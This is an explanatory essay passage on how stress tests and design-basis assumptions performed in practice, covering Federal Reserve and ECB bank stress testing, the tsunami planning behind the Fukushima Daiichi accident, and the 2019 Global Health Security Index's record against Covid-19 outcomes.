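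In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, released preliminary findings from an outside review by the firm Starling. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that, in Starling's view, supervisors knew or should have known of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses by March 2022. Starling attributed the delay to long-standing risk aversion among staff who thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and it cleared the 2018 changes of blame. Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that the review appeared to "rewrite history". She had earlier objected to the firm's ties to a former Federal Reserve official who had overseen the 2018 changes.

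Both reviews have a weakness as evidence on the 2018 law, because Barr, who led the first, had favoured stricter rules, and Bowman commissioned the second while she was loosening them. Starling's preliminary findings are mainly an assessment of three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell's *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026). But both reviews found that supervisors had the information and did not use it in time. In October 2026, Bowman said that supervisors had issued 54 formal findings against SVB since 2019, none of which addressed its core financial risks (The Ritz Herald, *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*).

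### How predictable the tests became

Banks that are tested every year get a good idea of what will be in the test. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala (2015) compared the losses that the Federal Reserve projected in 2013 and 2014 for banks in both rounds, and found them almost perfectly correlated. Some of this correlation is harmless, since a bank's loans change little in a year and a sound model should give similar results. But losses under the different scenarios within the 2014 test were also highly correlated. A second scenario adds little if it ranks the banks in the same order as the first, so Glasserman and Tangirala recommended more varied scenarios.

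Investors still learned something from the results. Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner (2017) found in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* unusually large share price movements and heavier trading when the Federal Reserve published the results.

Banks, by contrast, complained that the tests were too hard to predict. Both complaints can be true, because a researcher can forecast well which banks will lose most, while a bank's treasurer wants to know next year's buffer to a tenth of a percentage point and cannot see the model that sets it. Banks had called the tests subjective and onerous for years, according to Schroeder (2026), in *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*, and in 2024 their trade groups sued. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes Bowman's regret that the Federal Reserve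 had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. In October it proposed publishing its models, including their equations, variables, coefficients and known limitations, according to a staff memo (Federal Reserve, 2025). The public would also comment on the scenarios each year before the test. The Board adopted final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging starts in 2028. A bank with a buffer of 3 points one year and 5 the next will have to hold 4, so if a bank takes on more risk, its required buffer will at first rise by only half as much as it would without averaging.

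The rules also make the choice of market shock less important. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different shocks each year, and the Federal Reserve will count whichever causes the larger loss. The Fed expects the rules as a whole to halve the yearly swings in requirements without much change in the total, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*.

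Supporters of disclosure have a legal point, since a capital requirement can cost a bank billions and regulators do not normally impose such costs by a secret formula. Outsiders who can read the model may also find mistakes in it. Banking groups said after the vote that public participation would make the tests more accurate and help banks plan their capital.

Barr cast the only vote against. In October 2025 he had warned that disclosure would turn the test into an "ossified exercise" that gives "illusory comfort", partly because banks would game it (Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*). If the published model assigned a 5% loss to one kind of loan and 3% to another that was just as risky, a bank could move its lending into the second kind and cut its buffer without becoming safer. If every bank did the same, they would all end up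 holding the loans whose risk the model underestimates. OFHEO published its test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in full as a regulation and never updated it, which is a discouraging precedent for this kind of disclosure.

The first year gives a little evidence on each side. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* reports five public comments, and the trade groups that joined SIFMA (2026), a securities industry association, in a letter on the models had also written about the scenarios. That is not much outside scrutiny, but the final scenarios were substantially similar to the proposed ones, so the comments did not weaken them either.

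The Board left buffers unchanged until 2027 so that new ones could come from models the public had reviewed. Barr voted against the delay too, and in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) he called it an example of the stagnation he had predicted. Nobody can know whether banks will game the published models until several rounds of tests have taken place under the new rules, beginning in 2027.

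Some of the disagreement comes from using the same test to set capital requirements and to look for unknown weaknesses. A test that sets requirements ought to be stable, and banks ought to be able to see how it works, but finding unknown weaknesses requires a test that can surprise them. Barr called in September 2025 for separating the tests from capital requirements, according to Banking Dive. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, also wants supervisors to use the tests flexibly, to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, as 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Bowman plans to use the results in private discussions with banks about their weaknesses, though she is keeping the link to capital.

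### The European Central Bank's reverse test of 2026

The European Central Bank (ECB) takes part in an EU-wide stress test every second year and examines a single theme in the years between. For 2026 it chose geopolitical risk and had 110 banks carry out a reverse stress test, meant mainly to find weaknesses. It published the results in July as *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (ECB, 2026).

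Each bank had to find a geopolitical scenario that would cut its common equity ratio, the strictest measure of capital, by at least 3 percentage points. The ECB based this figure on past crises. Over the previous 15 to 20 years, the median annual fall among EU banking sectors that lost capital was about 2.25 to 2.5 percentage points. Around a fifth of the banks chose a higher target. Banks could assume changes in interest rates but no new government support. The ECB asked for the scenario most relevant to each bank, not necessarily the most likely one.

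Some of the banks' scenarios had a recession, and others had high inflation with weak growth. Interest rates rose in some and fell in others. This range was wider than the one American banks had faced in most years before 2022. About a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

According to the consultancy KPMG, most banks had settled their scenarios well before fighting broke out in the Gulf in late February 2026, and their attention to energy prices looked prescient. But the conflict also interrupted supplies of helium, urea and synthetic polymers, and few banks had the data to work out which of their borrowers would suffer. KPMG advises banks on stress testing, so it has some interest in finding that they lack capacity, but the ECB also called some banks' approach "rather rudimentary".

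The ECB found the banks' rescue plans reasonable individually but doubtful if carried out together. About 59% of the banks would suspend or cut dividends, 50% would reduce or stop new business, 40% would sell portfolios of assets and 22% would issue shares. Banks that sell assets in a crisis need buyers, who would be harder to find with so many banks selling. Daníelsson and his colleagues made the same objection to VaR in 2001. A bank cannot see the other 109 plans but the ECB can, which is a good argument for having a supervisor collect the results.

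Some banks also assumed that their lending would keep growing through the crisis, bringing in interest that offsets losses. In an ordinary stress test, this optimistic assumption makes the loss look smaller. In a reverse stress test the loss is fixed, so the bank needs a harsher scenario to reach it, and can then dismiss that scenario as far-fetched. The ECB noticed that banks differed greatly in how severe a shock they needed. A bank that needs an extreme shock may be safe, or its model may respond too little to bad news, and the ECB said the second possibility would be a cause for concern.

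The links between capital and cash were even weaker. Three years after SVB, several banks projected a large loss of capital with hardly any effect on their funding. The median liquidity coverage ratio fell from 186% to 163% over the year, still far above the required 100%. SVB's depositors ran the day after it announced its loss, and a bank can't model that sequence if it treats capital and funding losses as separate events.

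Unlike with the EU-wide test, the ECB does not use the results to set capital guidance for individual banks, although serious weaknesses in a bank's risk management could still raise its requirements. Banks therefore had less reason to hide a bad scenario than they do under a test that sets their capital buffer.

The ECB set the theme and the size of the loss and let banks devise the scenario. A bank that starts with a common equity ratio of 16%, roughly the euro-area average, would still have 13% after losing 300 basis points. That is a serious loss but well short of the failure that the Financial Services Authority asked British firms to imagine in 2009. The historical median also comes partly from crises in which governments put money into banks, so it probably understates what banks would lose without that help. A bank whose worst weakness has little to do with geopolitics, such as depositors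 who all know one another and can withdraw their money on the same day, could complete the exercise without describing that weakness.

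## The tsunami assumed at Fukushima Daiichi

A nuclear plant can run for decades on the design basis in its licence, the set of events it must withstand, whereas a bank supervisor can write a new scenario every year. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant on Japan's Pacific coast whose design basis included a tsunami 3.122 m high. The government accepted that height in 1966, when it licensed the first reactor. The licence still gave that figure on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a tsunami that reached 15.5 m on the site.

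The International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear plants, brought together about 180 experts to explain the accident. Its report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), traces the assumed tsunami height of 3.122 m to a single event. In May 1960 a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile sent a tsunami across the Pacific, which reached that height at the port of Onahama, 50 km south of the site. TEPCO adopted the figure without adding a margin. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) argues that giving a flood estimate to the nearest millimetre showed a false sense of accuracy.

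The natural ground at the site was 30 to 35 m above the sea. TEPCO cut it down to 10 m for the first four reactors and 13 m for the other two, and put the seawater pumps at 4 m. Lower ground made cooling water cheaper to pump, heavy equipment easier to land, and the foundations closer to solid rock. The reactors and pumps were all above the 3.1 m tsunami assumed in the design.

Engineers elsewhere in the 1960s also relied on historical records, but they usually allowed for how short those records were by assuming an earthquake somewhat larger than the largest on record and placing it at the nearest point to the plant where one could occur. TEPCO did neither. It could also have looked at similar coasts abroad. The Chilean earthquake and the magnitude 9.2 earthquake in Alaska in 1964 both struck the belt of plate boundaries around the Pacific that includes the Japan Trench, where the Pacific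 plate slides under Japan. The IAEA thinks planners could therefore have assumed an earthquake of magnitude 9 or more off Japan.

### The 2002 method

In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) published a method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants. It has four main steps:

1. Find the largest tsunamis on record at the site, and adjust a computer model of each earthquake until it reproduces the recorded heights.
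2. Divide the sea off Japan into zones and give each one a standard earthquake, based on the largest known there.
3. Vary the position, depth and angle of the fault, and simulate the tsunami each time.
4. Take the highest wave as the design tsunami, and check that it exceeds every tsunami on record at the site.

The highest wave in TEPCO's 145 simulations, 5.7 m, came from a zone off Fukushima where a magnitude 7.9 earthquake had struck in 1938. TEPCO rounded the magnitude up to 8. The third step allows for uncertainty about the details of a known earthquake, but not about where large earthquakes can happen. Nobody had a record of a great earthquake in the part of the trench facing the plant, so the method included no earthquake source there.

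The same method gave 13.6 m at Onagawa, a plant 120 km to the north run by the Tohoku Electric Power Company. Part of the difference is physical, because Onagawa stands on a V-shaped inlet that amplifies waves, while the coast at Fukushima is straight. But the coast near Onagawa had a much richer record of large tsunamis.

The society expected to update the method as knowledge improved. It left out the famous tsunami of 869 because researchers knew too little about its source, but nobody was responsible for deciding when new evidence was good enough. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), considered the method adequate but never asked utilities to apply it. TEPCO recalculated voluntarily and did not formally submit the results, so its licence stayed the same.

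| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height at Fukushima Daiichi | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Chilean tsunami of 1960 | 3.1 m | Made it the design basis |
| 2002 | JSCE method | 5.7 m | Raised the seawater pumps |
| 2007 | Fukushima Prefecture's disaster plan | about 5 m | None needed |
| 2008 | Government earthquake forecast, trial calculation | 8.4–10.2 m at the shore, 15.7 m at the southern end | Sought a review by JSCE |
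| 2008–09 | Tsunami of 869, trial calculation | 8.7–9.2 m | Searched for deposits, sought a review by JSCE |
| 2009 | JSCE method with new seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | Raised the seawater pumps |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | 13.1 m, with flooding up to 15.5 m | |

The sources disagree about whether TEPCO acted on the 2009 revision. Synolakis and Kânoğlu write that TEPCO did not follow it up and told NISA of it only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The IAEA lists the work on the pumps as complete, though it could not establish whether TEPCO had raised whole pumps or only their motors. Either way, the work protected the pumps against a wave of about 6 m but did not protect the buildings behind them.

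### What a short record can support

The weakness of using the largest recorded event is easy to calculate. Suppose that engineers have n years of records and a plant will run for another m years, and that all the years are alike and independent. The largest event of the whole n + m years is equally likely to fall in any one of them. The chance that it falls in the plant's lifetime, and so exceeds everything on record, is therefore

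m ÷ (n + m)

| Length of the record | Chance of a larger event in the next 40 years |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 29% |
| 400 years | 9% |
| 1,000 years | 4% |
| 10,000 years | 0.4% |

Regulators usually want a design basis that is exceeded only about once in 10,000 years, which means a 0.4% chance over 40 years. A planner who uses the largest event on record would need about 10,000 years of data to meet that standard, but the earthquake records used to license the plant began in 1611.

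The formula does not give the size of the new event, and a wave a few centimetres above the record might do no harm. Years are also not alike on a plate boundary, because strain builds up between earthquakes. A stretch of the boundary with no large earthquake on record may be building up strain unnoticed. TEPCO and the JSCE method treated the quiet stretch off Fukushima as though it produced no great earthquakes.

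### The government forecast and the 15.7 m calculation

In July 2002, by contrast, a government body called the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published its view that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. It put the chance over 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any one stretch of about 200 km. A 6% chance in 30 years is about once in 500 years, which is 20 times as often as the once-in-10,000-years event usually used for a design basis.

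In 2008, TEPCO's staff calculated what the forecast implied for the plant. The forecast did not include a detailed model of the fault, so they used one from the Meiji Sanriku earthquake of 1896, which had caused a 38 m tsunami farther north, and moved it south. The calculated wave reached 9.3 m at the pumps of the first four reactors and 15.7 m at the southern end of the site. The ground there was at 10 m, so the water would flood the area around the reactor buildings.

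Staff took the result to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, who decided to have JSCE study the forecast first. The utilities made that request in 2009, and TEPCO set up a working group on tsunami protection in August 2010. The IAEA found that TEPCO took no interim measures against the higher wave while it waited.

TEPCO had some official support for its doubts. In 2007 the Central Disaster Management Council, which advises the Cabinet Office on disasters, declined to plan for a large earthquake off Fukushima because it was unclear whether one could happen where none was on record. In 2006 TEPCO had presented a trial calculation that put the yearly chance of a tsunami above 10 m at between one in 100,000 and one in a million, though it did not treat that result as the real frequency. If the 2002 forecast was right and a large earthquake off Fukushima would flood the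 site, the yearly chance was at least 200 times higher.

### The Jogan tsunami of 869

The forecast relied on an argument about where earthquakes could happen, and there was also physical evidence of an old one. The Jogan earthquake of 869 sent a tsunami over the plain around Sendai, north of the plant. A 1974 catalogue of Pacific tsunamis put the earthquake at magnitude 8.6 and cited 19 earlier studies. Synolakis and Kânoğlu mention the catalogue to rebut the claim, made after the accident, that nobody had documented the event until 2001.

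Geologists later looked for sand left by the 869 Jōgan tsunami, and in 2008 Kenji Satake and colleagues proposed a model that placed the earthquake's source off Miyagi and Fukushima. TEPCO used the model to calculate a tsunami height of 8.7 to 9.2 m, enough to flood the pumps but not the ground around the reactors. TEPCO then dug five boreholes along the coast and found tsunami deposits in the two north of the plant but not in the three to the south. It considered this partly inconsistent with the model and proposed more investigation.

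That was a reasonable scientific response, since deposits could show where the wave had gone and so where the earthquake had been. But a 9 m wave already exceeded the 6.1 m wave that TEPCO had raised its pumps to withstand. An absence of deposits is also weak evidence on a coast with high cliffs. A seismologist on the committee that investigated the accident told the *Wall Street Journal* that the site had no record of great tsunami damage because a cliff had stood there.

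### How the plant lost its power

A reactor produces heat for months after it shuts down, so it needs cooling, and most cooling systems need electricity. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission advised in its 1990 design guidelines that designers need not consider a long loss of all alternating current, which runs large pumps. It expected operators to repair the power lines or the emergency generators in time. TEPCO's accident procedures also assumed that a reactor in trouble could draw power from a neighbouring one, and that batteries would always be available to run the instruments and valves.

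Planners in other countries were only somewhat more cautious. American research in the 1980s found that a total loss of AC power accounted for up to about half the risk of core damage at some plants. Regulators then asked plants to show that they could cope on batteries for a limited time, typically four to eight hours. The regulators generally did not consider that the batteries might be lost too.

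On 11 March the earthquake cut every power line to Fukushima Daiichi. Twelve of the 13 emergency diesel generators started as designed, and the other was out of service for inspection. The first wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake, and a larger one followed about ten minutes later. Most of the generators were in basements that flooded. Two newer ones, cooled by air instead of seawater, stayed dry on a ground floor, but their switchboards were in the basement below and flooded. Only one generator, at Unit 6, kept working, and staff used it to cool Units 5 and 6.

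Each reactor had at least two generators so that it would still have backup power if one failed. If each of two generators independently failed to start once in 100 attempts, both would fail once in 10,000 attempts. But a flood in a shared basement disables both at once. The IAEA concluded that the design formally met the requirements on backup power, although nobody had adequately checked for a single cause that could disable everything.

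Units 1, 2 and 4 lost their batteries too, because those were in basements. Unit 3's batteries were slightly higher and worked until they ran down. Staff connected car batteries to read the instruments. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted, and three hydrogen explosions wrecked reactor buildings.

Some of what followed was poor execution. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which can cool a reactor without pumps. Operators had switched it off just before the tsunami because the reactor was cooling faster than the rules allowed, and for some time afterward they did not realise it was off. They had trained on a simulator of Unit 3, which had no such system. But better training would not have restored the switchboards, and the accident procedures did not cover a plant without any power.

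The earthquake was also stronger than the plant's design allowed for. At Units 2, 3 and 5, the east–west shaking exceeded even the values TEPCO had reassessed in 2008, by 15% to 26%. Investigators for Japan's parliament suspected that the shaking had damaged Unit 1, but the IAEA concluded that it had not seriously affected safety. Japanese engineers used several methods to design for earthquakes and adopted the strictest result, so the buildings had spare strength. Floods, by contrast, have what engineers call a cliff edge, because water just below a doorway does no harm but slightly higher water can disable a whole floor of equipment.

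### The belief that it could not happen

Many people in Japan's nuclear industry believed that the country's plants were too safe to have a severe accident. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, wrote in 2015 that this widespread assumption was a major factor in the accident. It also helps explain why planners thought a short power cut was the worst they would face.

It also affected what regulators required. They recommended measures against severe accidents but did not require them, and operators had refresher training in them once every three years. In 2007 an IAEA mission suggested that the regulator develop a more systematic approach to accidents beyond the design basis, but the regulator did not do so. TEPCO admitted in 2012 that it had feared new safety measures would make people near its plants doubt that the plants were already safe. A company with that fear has a reason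 to avoid even a cheap precaution, because taking it amounts to admitting the danger.

TEPCO had still made some useful preparations. After an earthquake struck its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007, TEPCO fitted its reactors with connections for portable pumps. Workers at Fukushima Daiichi eventually used them to pump water into the damaged reactors, though they had not trained enough to do so quickly.

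### Onagawa and Tokai

Onagawa was the nearest plant to the source of the tsunami. The wave there was about 13 m high, close to the height at the shore of Fukushima Daiichi, but Onagawa shut down safely. The main difference was the height of the ground, which Tohoku Electric had set at 14.8 m. The earthquake lowered the site by about a metre, so the wave stopped less than a metre below ground level.

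In 1968, when Tohoku Electric was preparing to apply for a licence, its civil engineers interviewed local people and estimated that the highest tsunami would be about 3 m, nearly the same as TEPCO's figure. But they also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, whose heights at the site they did not know, and they set the ground level at 14.8 m instead of building as low as their estimate allowed. The company's formal estimate later rose to 9.1 m and then 13.6 m, and both times the ground was already high enough.

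Onagawa was also lucky that one of its five power lines survived. Seawater entered a reactor building's basement through a pump conduit, and some of the eight emergency generators failed. Synolakis and Kânoğlu list two as damaged in their table, but write in their text that only two survived.

Tokai Daini, about 100 km south of Fukushima Daiichi, had a smaller safety margin. In 2007 Ibaraki Prefecture published a new tsunami scenario for disaster planning. The nuclear regulator had not required the plant's owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, to use this scenario, but the company raised its tsunami estimate from 4.9 m to 5.7 m in response. It then built a higher wall around the plant's seawater pumps and finished one side on 9 March 2011. Two days later the tsunami reached about 5.4 m at the plant. Two of the three emergency generators kept running and powered the reactor's cooling.

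### Whether the evidence was good enough

Synolakis and Kânoğlu, tsunami specialists, argue that TEPCO could have prevented the accident by following international practice and inviting outside review. They rely heavily on a 1975 paper by the seismologist Masataka Ando, cited 369 times by the end of 2010, which suggested that the largest earthquakes along a plate boundary vary in size rather than simply repeating. A careful engineer would therefore have assumed that the largest known earthquake could strike anywhere along the coast. They find it inconceivable that plants so close together were designed for different earthquakes.

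TEPCO argued in its defence that the evidence was unsettled, and the points it made were largely true. It said that nobody had a record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, that every utility used the JSCE method, and that neither the disaster council nor the prefectures had included such a source. It also said that most Japanese seismologists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake possible there, and that the Jogan research was incomplete.

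There were reasons to doubt the 2002 forecast, but they do much less to justify the decision to wait. If a planner gave the forecast only a 20% chance of being right, a flood predicted every 500 years would still be expected every 2,500 years on average, four times as often as the usual standard of once in 10,000 years allows. To meet that standard, the planner would have to be 95% sure that the government's seismologists were wrong, and nobody in 2008 had grounds for so much confidence. These figures assume that any such earthquake would flood the site, as it did in TEPCO's calculation. Moving switchboards upstairs or making their rooms watertight would also have been useful whichever seismologists were right.

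The 15.7 m calculation was a less accurate warning than its closeness to the actual 15.5 m suggests. The real earthquake released about 16 times as much energy as the one in the forecast. Waves from different parts of the fault happened to arrive together at Fukushima Daiichi and reinforce each other, which did not happen at TEPCO's other plant a few kilometres south. The IAEA says nobody had realised this was possible. In TEPCO's calculation, the water was highest at the southern end of the site, and the wave directly in front of the first four reactors stayed below 10 m. A sea wall built only to that calculation might not have stopped the real wave.

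### The court rulings

Japanese courts have disagreed about the same evidence. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state did not owe damages to residents who had fled. The majority reasoned that even if the government had ordered TEPCO to act on the forecast, TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall sized for the tsunami it had calculated, and the actual tsunami, which was much larger, would still have flooded the plant. One of the four judges, Mamoru Miura, dissented and argued that the government could also have required watertight buildings.

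A month later the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives, including Muto, to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen (then nearly $100 billion) in a suit that shareholders had brought on the company's behalf. The court considered the 2002 forecast reliable enough to act on, and thought that watertight doors would probably have prevented the disaster.

Two rulings in 2025 favored the executives. In March the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another former executive, Ichiro Takekuro, on charges of professional negligence resulting in death. In June the Tokyo High Court overturned the 13.3 trillion yen award, finding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami from the evidence they had.

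The rulings do not settle whether better planning would have prevented the accident, because courts decide whether particular people broke a legal duty, and a criminal court needs strong proof to convict. An executive may have no legal duty to shut down a plant because of a disputed forecast and still have good reason to protect its switchboards. The 2022 rulings also differed on what TEPCO would have built, which judges can only guess.

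### Design rules since 2011

Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012, and new rules followed in 2013. Existing plants must now meet new standards, a practice called backfitting, so they can no longer rely on outdated assumptions accepted when they were licensed. The design tsunami must allow for several sources, including landslides and combinations of events. It must also be higher than any past tsunami that researchers can infer from records or deposits. Plants need several layers of protection, such as a sea wall and watertight doors, and measures against core damage if an event exceeds the design basis.

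In 2016, JSCE revised its method to include a way to calculate probabilities with a logic tree, in which each disputed assumption becomes a branch with a weight. Engineers can give a forecast such as the one from 2002 a weight of 20%, whereas the 2002 method in effect gave it zero. They still need expert judgement to agree on the weights, but the method makes a decision to ignore a minority view visible.

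The IAEA's *Design Considerations for Nuclear Power Plants Against Tsunamis* (June 2025) is non-binding expert guidance. It recommends that designers choose a second tsunami, larger than the design basis, and check for cliff edges. To choose it, they can multiply the design loads by a factor, use a probability calculation, or take the largest credible event.

Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor is the simplest method, but it carries over any error in the estimate. Engineers commonly apply a factor of 1.5 to earthquake shaking, and Synolakis and Kânoğlu ask why nobody did something similar for floods. At Fukushima Daiichi, 1.5 times the 2009 estimate of 6.1 m would have been about 9.2 m, still below the 10 m ground, so the check would not have shown that the basements could flood. TEPCO would have needed a factor of about 2.5 to match the height of the actual tsunami.

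Where designers rely on barriers, the IAEA also advises them to have at least two independent ones, to assume that these fail one after another, and to work out the effect on the whole plant. Like a bank's reverse stress test, this exercise starts from the failure, so it does not depend on an estimate of the wave. At Fukushima Daiichi it would have started with water in the turbine buildings, and the engineers would soon have had to consider the switchboards in the basement.

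## The 2019 Global Health Security Index and what happened in the pandemic

The Global Health Security Index scored nearly every country's pandemic readiness in October 2019, only months before Covid-19 tested them. This allowed a much broader comparison than the 2011 tsunami, after which investigators could compare Fukushima Daiichi with only a few other plants. The index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, but both then had high death rates, and researchers have argued ever since about whether it measured the wrong things.

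### How the index worked

The *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019) scored 195 countries using 140 questions in six categories. A team from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote the questions. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, collected the data, and 21 experts from 13 countries advised the team.

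| Category | Example of a question | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Must companies screen orders for synthetic DNA? | 16.3% |
| Detection and reporting | Does the country have a trained field epidemiologist for every 200,000 people? | 19.2% |
| Rapid response | Must the country test its emergency operations centre every year? | 19.2% |
| Health system | Does the country have an up-to-date strategy for its health workforce? | 16.7% |
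| Compliance with international norms | Has the country filed its reports under the Biological Weapons Convention? | 15.8% |
| Risk environment | How much confidence do people have in the government? | 12.8% |

The team used the answers to score each category out of 100, then combined the six scores with these weights. A country that scored zero for risk environment, which covers politics, social conditions and infrastructure, would lose less than 13 points overall. The United States came first in four categories but only 19th in that one, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. It still came first overall with 83.5, ahead of the UK with 77.9. The world average was 40.2, and Cameron and colleagues concluded that no country was fully prepared.

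The 2019 Global Health Security Index used only public information, so countries got no credit for capacities they had not publicly documented. Its researchers asked all 195 governments to check the data on their countries. Sixteen replied, not including the US or the UK.

### What the makers assumed

The index covered every biological threat from a natural outbreak to an engineered weapon, so its score included laboratory security, which does little to slow a virus that is already spreading. Its scenario also rested on assumptions about how governments and the public would behave.

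The index's makers assumed that governments would use the capacities they had on paper. They knew this might not happen, so they tried to look beyond plans by giving credit for regular exercises. Fewer than 5% of countries showed that they tested their emergency operations centre every year or were required to. But exercises test whether staff can do their jobs, and can't show whether a president will let them. According to Baum, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining covid-19 performance*, the US scored well for training epidemiologists, but politicians then kept its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from applying their work.

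The index drew on the International Health Regulations, binding rules that aim to control disease without disrupting trade and travel. Countries lost points on one indicator if they had restricted trade or travel during an earlier outbreak without international support. Cameron and colleagues had good reasons to describe small islands as especially vulnerable. Such islands have few health workers and are far from their suppliers, and in 2007 the Zika virus infected more than 70% of the people on Yap, an island in Micronesia. The 40 small island developing states averaged 28.9, and only Singapore scored above the world average. But an island can control who arrives more easily than a country with long land borders.

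Public trust did count, but only as one part of the category with the lowest weight.

### The first verdicts

Six months into the pandemic, the online magazine Think Global Health reported that countries with higher scores on the index had higher recorded death rates in the 50 days after their first death. Vietnam, ranked 50th, was among the most successful at containing the virus.

Baum and colleagues compared the index scores with cumulative death rates as of 19 October 2020 and found that countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates. The correlation was weak, at 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means a straight line explains about 12% of the variation (0.35 squared). They offered ten explanations, including geography, political leadership, inequality, sick pay and the gap between having a capacity and using it. They contrasted the US and the UK with New Zealand, which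 had ranked 35th.

These explanations came after people had seen which countries did well, and some of the successes did not last. Vietnam, for example, had recorded more than 30,000 Covid deaths by the end of 2021.

The index's own team then published a more careful test, *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security*. Rose, Paterra and colleagues used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. They compared countries' totals 100, 300, 400 and 500 days after each country's first confirmed case, with 112 to 128 countries at each point. Their regressions included 12 of the index's indicators and several factors from outside it.

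The outside factors were most strongly linked to fewer deaths. After 500 days, each extra point on a 100-point scale of perceived honesty in government was associated with 3.7 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people. Islands had about 121 fewer than non-island countries that were similar on the other factors. Countries with more social cohesion, meaning people's willingness to cooperate, also had fewer deaths throughout.

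Countries that scored higher on some of the index's indicators had more excess deaths at 100 days. This was true for exercising response plans and for leaving trade and travel open. Neither result is strong evidence, because nearly three-quarters of countries scored zero for exercises and only ten lost any marks for restrictions.

Rose and colleagues also chose the 12 indicators by repeatedly dropping the least significant ones until about two-thirds of those left were significant. This favours indicators that fit the data by chance. They picked the outside factors from recent research and expert advice, which is somewhat safer, though some of that research was already about Covid.

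*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a study of 177 countries, found that countries with more trust in government and in other people tended to have lower infection rates. It found no meaningful link between infection rates and preparedness scores.

### How age and missing deaths can reverse a correlation

A better-prepared country can have a higher death rate simply because its people are older and it counts its deaths more completely. In this made-up example, country B has twice country A's death rate at every age.

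| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Index score | 80 | 40 |
| Share of people aged 65 or over | 20% | 4% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people under 65 | 25 | 50 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people aged 65 or over | 800 | 1,600 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people of all ages | 180 | 112 |
| Share of deaths that the country records | all | a quarter |
| Recorded deaths per 100,000 people | 180 | 28 |

Country A has the higher death rate because it has five times as many old people, who are far more likely to die of Covid. Country B also records only a quarter of its Covid deaths, so A's recorded rate is more than six times B's. Anyone comparing recorded deaths would conclude that the index ranked the two countries in the wrong order.

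A researcher can correct for age by calculating how many deaths B would have had at A's death rates, which is 0.96 × 25 + 0.04 × 800, or 56 per 100,000. B's true figure of 112 is twice that, which is the correct ratio. But B's recorded figure of 28 is half of 56, so B still looks better than A if the researcher corrects for age but not for missing deaths. Think Global Health used recorded deaths, which may explain why it still found a reversed link after adjusting for age.

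### Corrected comparisons

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) made both corrections for 183 countries. It took estimates of excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, and divided each country's figure by the number it would have had at American death rates for each age group. Before the age correction, the correlation between score and excess deaths was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. Afterwards it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to do better.

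The link remained after adjusting for national income. A score five points higher on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79. Using a reference country other than the US made almost no difference.

But when Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's estimates with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link disappeared. Five more points then changed the ratio by 0.07 or 0.01, instead of −0.21. They noted that these two sets of estimates rely more on reported Covid deaths, which poorer countries often undercount. That is a fair reason to prefer IHME's figures, but it isn't decisive, because many low-scoring countries do not register all deaths and their excess deaths come from a model whichever source a researcher uses. The result therefore depends partly on how many unrecorded deaths the model adds in those countries. Only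 the risk environment category was linked to the ratio with all three sources.

Four of the researchers also had a stake in the result. Jennifer Nuzzo and Jessica Bell had led the index, and two others had sat on its expert panel. The paper still includes the test that undermined its main finding.

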